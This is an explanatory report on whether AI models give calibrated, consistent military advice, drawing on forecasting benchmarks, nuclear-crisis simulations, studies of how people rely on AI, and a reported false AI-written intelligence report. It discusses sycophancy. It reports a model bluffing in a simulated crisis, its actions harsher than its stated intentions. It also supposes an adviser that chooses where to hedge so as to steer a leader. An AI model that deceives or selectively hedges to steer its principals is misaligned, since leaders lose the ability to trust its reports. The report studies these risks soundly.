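A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question can be poorly calibrated on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model's calibration on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 such problems that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained.

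| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average estimate of its chance of solving a problem was 62 percent, but it solved 10 percent of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. Its discrimination was 0.71, however, so its estimates did help distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75 percent or higher and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. A military planner can make the same mistake with a plan whose opening moves look sound.

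The comparison with war is loose because the model was predicting its own success, not events in the world. It had also picked the problems because they looked solvable, which favors problems that were harder than they looked.

Financial markets offer one test of whether calibration on benchmarks carries over to real events. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, studied Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and had reportedly done well on calibration benchmarks. Each Friday for 88 weeks from January 2025, they asked it whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would close lower four weeks later. Jev's forecasts averaged 48 percent, but the index fell only 38 percent of the time. Jev overestimated the chance of large falls even more. Falls of over 10 percent happen about 4 percent of the time, but its forecasts for them averaged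 16 to 24 percent, depending on the information it was given.

But errors like these are often easy to correct. Zając and Dyrek shifted all of Jev's forecasts so that their average matched the index's long-run record, without using any results from the test period. If forecasts average 48 percent and the event happens 37 percent of the time, the shift multiplies the odds in every forecast by about 0.64, which turns 60 percent into about 49. This correction reduced Jev's calibration error from 0.10 to 0.015.

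That correction relied on 35 years of weekly prices. Nobody has a comparable record for hostage rescues, and people can disagree about which past rescues resemble the current one. Even after the correction, Jev could not predict the market's direction better than the historical average did.

### Models against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are closer to a leader's situation than exams are, because nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts. The 2026 results are strong evidence that models can also do well on questions whose answers are not yet known.

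ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

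Some of the benchmark's questions come from regularly updated data, including a database of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events, which are more like a leader's decisions. Cassi's system also ranked above the typical superforecaster on this second group of questions.

Critics have two good objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a firm that sells human forecasts, points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would have done since, and acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, notes that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore score well by staying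 close to the market price, which a leader planning a secret raid would not have.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The scores below compare a team of top bots with the professionals. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

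| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the team of professionals and the team of the ten best bots in the latest season. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and combining all 274 bots gave a much worse score (−12.08) than combining the best ten. A government that buys a single model should not expect it to match the bot team.

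These comparisons score the overall accuracy of probabilities and do not isolate calibration, where the evidence is less favorable. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that leading models overestimate the probability of events on prediction markets, and that versions that reason at length do worse. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any leading model it was tested against, including Claude Opus 4.5. Even this model's probabilities were therefore off by about 13 percentage points on average, as when a model states 78 percent and the real figure is 65. Newer models may do better.

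Tournament questions are also easier to research than most military ones. Metaculus's examples of typical questions include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Both have a public history, a clear deadline and an answer that nobody disputes. Forecasting whether a raid will succeed depends on secret reports, and people may argue afterwards about what counted as success.

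### Few decisions, many smaller forecasts

A government will never order enough raids to check its adviser's calibration directly. Suppose the adviser gives each of ten raids an 80 percent chance of success, when the real chance is 60 percent. The probability that eight or more succeed is still about one in six, and if that happens the adviser will look well calibrated or even too cautious.

But a recommendation to raid depends on smaller forecasts, such as whether the captors will move the hostages within two days, whether the neighboring country's radar will detect the helicopters, and whether an informant's latest report is true. Similar questions come up every week in ordinary intelligence work, so an adviser can build up hundreds of scored forecasts without a war. If events the adviser rated 80 percent likely really happened only 60 percent of the time, 400 such forecasts would almost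 certainly show the discrepancy.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a system to keep such a record. Analysts would enter each judgment as structured data, including how reliable they think a source is and how much weight it deserves. Nobody could revise an entry afterwards, and the system would score it once the outcome was known. When a forecast failed, analysts could trace the error to a particular source or assumption. The article comes from people who build such systems, and they concede that they haven't yet demonstrated theirs over a long record.

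This is the best available reply to the doubt about rare decisions, but an adviser who is well calibrated on separate forecasts may still misjudge their combination. Suppose that a raid will succeed if, and only if, the hostages are in the compound and the floor plan is accurate. A well-calibrated adviser gives the location an 80 percent chance of being right and the floor plan 70 percent. If the two are independent, the raid has a 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 percent, chance of success. But if both come from the same informant, they may well be right or wrong together. Depending on how the two are linked, the true chance could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Scoring the separate forecasts cannot narrow that range, so the adviser would also need a record of forecasts about combinations of events.

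### Results that nobody sees

A recommendation is a claim that one option is better than the others. A government can almost never check the whole claim, because it sees the outcome of only the option it chose. If a president orders a raid to free hostages, for example, nobody will learn whether talks would have freed them.

Calibration can still be scored on forecasts whose answers don't depend on the leader's decision. For example, whether a building holds a reactor doesn't depend on what the government decides to do about it, and investigators may later establish the answer. Much of what intelligence analysts assess is of this kind, but the forecast a leader cares about most is what will happen if the troops go in, which does depend on the decision.

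Choosing among options also creates an error that a general calibration test can miss. Suppose a model compares four plans that each have a 50 percent chance of success, and it is equally likely to estimate each one at 40 or 60. Over all plans, its errors cancel out. But the model recommends a plan with the highest estimate, and in 15 cases out of 16 at least one of the four gets a 60. The recommended plan's average estimate is

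$$\frac{15}{16} \times 60 + \frac{1}{16} \times 40 = 58.75 \text{ percent},$$

almost nine points too high. The more plans the model considers, the worse this gets. GPT-5.6's choice of mathematics problems probably suffered from the same effect. A developer can measure the error in simulations by scoring the estimates for recommended plans separately from the rest.

### Evidence planted by an opponent

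Exam questions are not designed to deceive the model, but captors might try to. Suppose a type of intercepted message turns up at 90 percent of the sites where hostages are held and at 10 percent of the sites where they are not. If a compound had a 50 percent chance of holding the hostages, intercepting such a message there raises the chance to 90 percent.

Now suppose that captors who are hiding hostages elsewhere plant such a message at half of the empty sites that would otherwise have none. The message then turns up at 55 percent of empty sites, and the correct estimate is only

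$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.55} \approx 62 \text{ percent}.$$

A model calibrated on cases without deception would still say 90.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how models cope with opponents who mislead them. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, the models predicted the other side's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne placed the actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

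In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate. But on his scale, major conventional operations are at 80 and nuclear posturing is at 175, so a model could mistake one for the other with even a typical error.

Some of the worst mistakes came in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. That long record misled Gemini, which noted the pattern and predicted a conventional mobilization. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

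The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain all of the change. The error figures show that an opponent's past behavior can be a poor guide just when the stakes are highest, but they do not measure calibration.

Human analysts also fall for planted evidence, which matters if the leader is choosing between a model and a person, but that is no reason to trust the model's stated confidence. Developers can address the problem more directly by including deception in their tests. A simulation like Payne's produces hundreds of forecasts against opponents who bluff, and anyone can score them. But real opponents adapt, and a foreign intelligence service that can buy the same commercial model could test false evidence on it until something fools the model.

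### The same crisis, asked again

A model's advice may change even when the evidence stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test of this in nuclear policy. It presented eight models with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, and varied which country was seeking advice. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

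| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear in some answers, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Requiring five identical answers is a strict standard, since a model that gave the same answer 85 percent of the time would meet it on only about 44 percent of prompts. But Jensen and colleagues also found that at least four of the five answers matched on only 67 percent of prompts, so on the other third no option appeared more than three times. The mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear advice is more worrying. Most of these nuclear answers were threats, since no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.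 Still, a leader who asked once could have been advised to threaten a nuclear strike, when asking again would have produced non-nuclear advice.

Some inconsistency is reasonable when two options are almost equally good. Human experts might also split between them, but the study has no human answers for comparison. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency is not a sign of good judgment. The multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so the results may not describe the models a government would buy now.

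In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise an American president on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and let them answer freely. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date. In one reply, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being. In another, it recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses for the fleet and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

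A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. Lowering it made the advice more consistent, but even at zero, where the researchers took only the model's most likely answer, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the advice. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore only hide the problem from a leader, since an aide who repeats a question will get the same answer each time, though another aide who phrases it differently can get a different one.

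### Two leaders and one probability

Even if a model gave a perfectly calibrated and stable estimate of 56 percent for a raid, a leader would need more than that number to decide.

Suppose a president and a prime minister each have citizens held hostage abroad. Both accept that a raid has a 56 percent chance of success, and both value waiting and negotiating at 0.3, on a scale where saving all the hostages is 1 and losing them all is 0. The president's citizens are held by a criminal gang that no government supports, so the further harm of a failed raid is fairly small, say 0.2. The prime minister's citizens are held inside a nuclear-armed neighbor, where a failed raid could start a war. The prime minister counts that risk as heavily as the hostages' lives, at 1.

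With the earlier rule for when a raid is the better choice, the thresholds are

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.2}{1 + 0.2} \approx 42 \text{ percent} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.3 + 1}{1 + 1} = 65 \text{ percent}.$$

The president should order the raid and the prime minister should wait. Both are right, and better forecasting would not bring them together.

A model's recommendation contains such weights too, and Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the weights differ by country. The eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. These differences may reflect countries' actual nuclear policies rather than bias. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons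 first. But a leader who receives only the recommendation cannot see or object to the weights the model applied.

### An adviser that favors one answer

Besides making honest mistakes, an adviser can lean toward one option, perhaps because the leader seems to want it. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The incident shows that sycophancy can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't show how sycophancy would affect advice on war.

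The nuclear benchmark is closer to the subject. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. An anxious leader might well phrase a question that way. These additions made three of the eight models recommend nuclear threats or strikes more often, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. They did not significantly reduce such advice in any model.

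Part of this shift may be justified, because a threat to a country's survival is a reason to consider stronger measures. The shift therefore does not prove that the models were deferring to anyone. The prompts on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons all included a local official's opinion. Comparing them with prompts that left the opinion out would have been a good test of deference, but there were no such prompts on these topics.

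A model should change its estimate when a president objects with new evidence, such as "The informant was arrested this morning", but not when the president only expresses disappointment, such as "I expected better odds". The forecasting survey found that models react too little, and inconsistently, to new evidence from after their training. A model could therefore ignore the arrest and still give in to the disappointment. That combination is conjecture, but an aide could test for it by sending the model both kinds of objection and comparing the results.

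Bias toward one option is hardest to notice when every estimate is defensible. Suppose competent analysts could defend a range of values for each estimate in the hostage case. An adviser who wants the raid can choose the end of each range that favors it, and one who wants talks can choose the other end.

| Estimate | Defensible range | Middle | Adviser who wants the raid | Adviser who wants talks |
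|---|---|---|---|---|
| The location is right | 75–85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| If so, the raid frees the hostages | 65–75% | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| **The raid succeeds** | | **56%** | **64%** | **49%** |
| **Talks free the hostages** | 40–60% | **50%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The raid is 6 points ahead on the middle figures. One adviser puts it 24 points ahead and the other puts it 11 points behind, though neither has stated a number that an expert would call wrong.

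An adviser can get a similar effect without changing any number by choosing where to express doubt. For example, the adviser might say, "The raid has a 56 percent chance, though this depends heavily on one informant. Talks have a 50 percent chance." If the evidence behind the estimate for talks is just as thin, the warning about the informant is true but misleading, because the leader will trust the estimate for talks more than they should.

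Researchers have shown parts of this behavior in models. ChatGPT hedged unevenly in Belem and colleagues' headline experiment. In Payne's simulation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. At higher levels of escalation, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Relying only on a record of small, safe forecasts is therefore risky, because a player can be truthful about those and still mislead when the stakes are high.

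But Claude was misleading an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, not a leader it was supposed to serve. Neither study shows a model choosing its hedges to steer a leader toward a military option, so that danger remains conjecture. A model might also do this without intending to, if it had learned to write persuasive recommendations.

An ordinary calibration test could easily miss a lean toward the adviser's preferred option. Suppose that among the adviser's 85 percent estimates, the claims that favor that option come true 80 percent of the time and those that count against it come true 90 percent of the time. If there are equally many of each, 85 percent come true overall and the adviser looks perfectly calibrated. To find the lean, an auditor has to score the two groups separately. At probabilities near 80 percent, the auditor needs about 250 forecasts in each group to distinguish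 a five-point lean clearly from chance.

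## How far people rely on an AI that states its confidence

Even if a developer solves all these problems, so that a model is right 60 percent of the time when it says it is 60 percent sure, the number helps only if the leader pays attention to it. Researchers have tested how people react to stated confidence by showing them a model's answers with different expressions of certainty.

Some of these experiments measure whether people believe an answer, and others measure whether they act on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, calls the attitude "trust" and the behavior "reliance". A minister may doubt a model's answer and still act on it because nobody has offered a better one.

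### What models know and what users think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers, measured from token probabilities, with people's confidence in those answers. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They could not see the token probabilities.

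In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations as the models normally write them. The table compares how well the token probabilities and the participants' judgments separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Type of question | Discrimination of token probabilities | Discrimination of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
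| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their calibration error was about 0.29, and it was almost the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. This suggests that leaders' own experience may not help them spot a weak answer, although the participants rated their own knowledge and few were experts.

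The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of token probabilities, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. Someone who assumes that a chatbot is usually right will misjudge its accuracy less on easier questions, which it usually answers correctly.

### Hedges work, but so does length

The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write in nine styles, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths (long, short or no explanation). For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, which let them isolate the effect of the words.

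For all three models, participants gave the lowest probabilities to answers marked "not sure" and the highest to those marked "sure". The statistical evidence for both steps up in probability was very strong.

They also rated answers with longer explanations as more likely to be correct, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A long paper from human analysts at least shows that someone spent time on the question. A language model can produce ten pages almost as easily as one, so a leader can learn very little from their length.

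Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may make this worse. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model could therefore learn to write explanations that are more convincing than its knowledge justifies.

### When a warning improves the decision

When the researchers then looked only at cases where the hedge happened to match the model's token probability, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for training models to hedge faithfully. But the same participants had also read many hedges that did not match, so the study doesn't show how people would treat a model whose hedges they had learned to rely on.

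The matching hedges did not help participants answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same one 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

The questions had four options. If participants had rejected the model's answer and picked at random from the other three, they would have been right

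$$\frac{1 - 0.39}{3} \approx 20 \text{ percent}$$

of the time. They did better than that, so they knew something about the subject, but not enough to improve on the model. The hedge warned them that an answer might be wrong without helping them find the right one.

The same warning may be more useful to a leader than to the participants, who had to choose an answer. A leader can ask for another photograph or call off the raid. Suppose a raid is justified only if there is at least a 75 percent chance that the hostages are in the compound. Learning that the chance is only 50 percent changes the decision, even if nobody has a better idea of where the hostages are.

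In another experiment, hedges did improve people's answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested 404 people on medical questions, some of whom saw answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When those answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Impersonal wording in an intelligence report may therefore warn readers less effectively than a chatbot's first-person hedges.

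The two studies are compatible, because the benefit of a hedge depends on whether people can find a better answer once they doubt the first. But models' hedges often don't reflect how uncertain the models are, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that this puts people at risk of relying on wrong answers. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, its human experiments used a simulated trivia task rather than real model answers, so they are better evidence of how people react to phrases than of how they would treat a particular product.

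### Explanations and sources as signs of confidence

A model can also seem confident without mentioning its confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people thought aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Whether they relied on an answer seemed to depend on its explanation, any inconsistencies in that explanation, and its sources. In a controlled experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or inconsistent explanations.

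Citations help a political leader judge whether an answer is right only if someone reads the sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or the model made them up, but that their trust typically falls once they check a reference and find it inaccurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports similarly mixed results from later research, in which access to sources may help people find errors but citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly.

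Interfaces can make people think harder, for example by having them give their own judgment before they see the model's recommendation. This may reduce over-reliance, but a busy leader may not be willing to make the extra effort.

People may also put in less effort as they get used to a model. A March 2026 article in Defense One describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Better hedges could not fix that, because these users already knew not to trust the answer.

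### Advice in a security setting

Most of these participants answered trivia or medical questions, and nothing serious depended on their answers. People might be more careful when lives are at stake. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on automated advice and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good.

In their 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in an international security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty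 of the task, people's confidence in their own ability, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

If this pattern holds for politicians, a minister who has read a few articles about AI and used a chatbot could be more likely to over-rely on AI than one who has avoided the subject. But the participants were members of the public, and ministers have staff who can challenge their judgment.

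### The British exercise

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied people much closer to the top of a government. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The project ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and included a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from many departments and agencies talked through an imaginary crisis.

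The crisis concerned the security of an election. The officials discussed intelligence assessments based on the output of a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The researchers invented the classifier and its results but made sure such a system was technically plausible. They also interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in groups. Their main findings draw on the whole project.

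National security decision-makers wanted strong assurance about an AI system's performance and security before acting on intelligence from it. Without a robust process for providing it, they generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. In an election, for example, they might accept a finding that thousands of accounts had posted the same message, but doubt the system's explanation of who was behind it. They were also more willing to trust an AI finding when a non-AI source that people could interpret supported it.

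These habits are sensible. Officials can often check whether an event happened, while a claim about its cause usually depends on more assumptions. A second source helps if its errors are independent of the first source's. But the decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly, so some were probably much better able than others to judge what kind of assurance to ask for.

The exercise is only moderate evidence of how governments would behave in a real crisis. Sixteen people are too few to measure how common an attitude is, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The discussion centered on an AI system, which gave participants a reason to think about its weaknesses. A classifier's output may also be easier to doubt than a language model's prose because it looks more like a reading from a machine.

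The project covered strategic decisions, such as those a national security council makes, but not operational or tactical ones. It also left out the possibility that an enemy had tampered with the system.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A case from the war in Iran suggests that people can be much less careful in the field. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in spring 2026. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

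CNN had four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Menon, in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. The fullest retelling, ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), makes it possible to reconstruct how the report came about:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, provided intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
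2. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly concluded that the cargo was linked to a nuclear weapons program.
4. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report.
5. The analyst circulated the report.

Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation. Press accounts do not name these officials or explain why they looked again. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government.

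The accounts of the case mention no probability word, confidence level or caveat in the report, though it may have had one. A prominent label like the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's would have told readers at once that AI was involved, but officials learned this only when they investigated. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

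The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first. A colleague who saw the answer on a chatbot's screen would have known where it came from, and might well have asked what it was based on. The finished report looked like the work of a system with trained analysts and reviewers, although the formatting had added no evidence. Hughes and colleagues had warned in 2024 about two of the factors involved. A model's output can mix sources of different reliability, and errors can compound when one model works on another's output.

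Some arithmetic shows how much a second source could have helped. Suppose one in 1,000 ships that analysts check carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. For every 1,000 ships, it will raise one true alarm and about ten false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be true.

Now suppose that a cargo expert checks each alarm without seeing the chatbot's reasoning, and confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 10 percent of the false ones. The chance that a confirmed alarm is true is

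$$\frac{1 \times 0.9}{1 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.1} \approx 47 \text{ percent}.$$

The check removes nine out of ten false alarms and raises the chance that the claim is true fivefold, but that chance is still no better than even. For a claim this rare and serious, a commander would want more than one check before sending soldiers onto a Chinese ship.

The case also needs corroboration, because the many news stories about it all rest on CNN's reporting. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

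Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for independent inspectors to have unrestricted access to the facts. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. It is also slightly unclear who distributed the report, since the senators' letter says the Pacific headquarters did, while ynet says the analyst did.

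### Why officials were wary in one case and forces moved in the other

The most likely explanation is that the British officials knew they were dealing with AI and so could apply special caution, while the American forces apparently did not know. If this is right, the exercise measured how officials treat intelligence that they know comes from AI, and the ship case shows what can happen when that information isn't passed on.

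But knowing might not have been enough, because the British decision-makers trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes. An official with the same habit could have accepted the chatbot's factual claim about the ship's cargo. That habit makes sense only when the fact is easy to identify, and working out what a ship is carrying from a manifest and scattered intercepts takes a good deal of inference.

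Time probably mattered as well, because officials in an exercise can insist on corroboration without the risk that a real ship gets away. In a real case, a ship that seems to be carrying nuclear components may reach port or transfer its cargo before anyone finds a second source. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI output by hand can use up the time the AI saved.

The two groups also faced different decisions. The British officials were discussing what they would need before making a major strategic choice. The American forces had started to prepare, which may be reasonable on weak evidence because it keeps an option open. Sending up aircraft is a much smaller step than boarding the ship, and officials did examine the evidence before anyone boarded. On this view, the forces behaved less recklessly than the headlines suggest. The check still came uncomfortably late, since preparations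 make an operation harder to call off and the mere presence of armed aircraft near a foreign ship can cause an incident.

The institutions around them also differed. The British exercise was part of a project on using AI carefully. The Pentagon adopted a strategy in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force. Its principles require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler reports that CNN found different parts of the military and intelligence agencies using different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produced. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. A larger office might not have caught this report, but it could have helped set a single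 standard for verification.

One dramatic case cannot show how often such errors happen, because journalists rarely hear about AI-assisted reports that turn out to be correct and cannot cover false ones that no one has caught. The publicity could also lead officials to trust AI too little. Hughes and colleagues describe how decision-makers might disregard one AI system because a different one had recently failed in public. For example, a leader might dismiss a sound warning because of the Chinese ship case.

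An experiment could separate the two most important explanations: that officers did not know AI had written the report, and that they had too little time to decide. Researchers could give officers the same false report, with or without a notice that AI had written it, and allow them either an hour or a day to decide. If the notice reduced errors more than the extra time did, clear labels would prevent many such errors. If officers with only an hour acted on the report despite the notice, labels would do little good, and someone would have to check the intelligence before officers received it.

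## How AI military advice should state its uncertainty

An "AI-generated" label gives a leader a reason to be cautious but doesn't show how cautious to be. The advice also has to state how likely its claims are, which it can do in several formats.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the hostages are in the compound, and an 80 percent chance that a raid will free them if they are. A raid on the wrong building frees nobody, so the overall chance of success is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56 percent. The table shows this advice in five formats. The track record in the last row is invented.

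| Format | The advice |
|---|---|
| Words alone | The hostages are likely in the compound. If so, a raid will very likely free them. |
| Numbers alone | The chance is 70 percent that they are there and 80 percent that a raid then frees them, or 56 percent overall. |
| Words with ranges | They are likely (55–80 percent) there. If so, a raid will very likely (80–95 percent) free them. |
| Likelihood and analytic confidence | A raid has a 56 percent chance of success. Our analytic confidence is low because the location depends on one informant. |
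| Likelihood and track record | The chance that they are there is 70 percent. Similar estimates from this system came true in 168 of 240 cases. |

### The case for and against each format

Words such as "likely" are quick to write, and they suit the emails and phone calls in which analysts give much of their advice. They also avoid suggesting a precision that nobody has. But they work badly when a plan has more than one step. Suppose a raid has one step that is "likely" to succeed and a second that is "very likely" to succeed if the first does. On the official American scale, the raid's chance of success is between 44 percent (0.55 × 0.80) and 76 percent (0.80 × 0.95), so the leader cannot tell whether it will probably fail or has about a three in four chance of success. The problem gets worse with longer plans. If a plan has three steps and each is "likely" once the earlier ones have succeeded,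 its overall chance is between 17 and 51 percent, so the advice on each step can sound encouraging even though the whole plan has at best about an even chance.

Numbers avoid this problem because a leader can multiply them and compare the result with a threshold. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the Cipher Brief article that proposed scoring analysts' recorded judgments, also argues for giving conclusions as "calibrated, quantified probability rather than verbal estimate". The probabilities would come from a large collection of analysts' judgments, which the system would score against real events. If a chatbot simply answers "85 percent" when someone asks how sure it is, there is no such record to justify the number.

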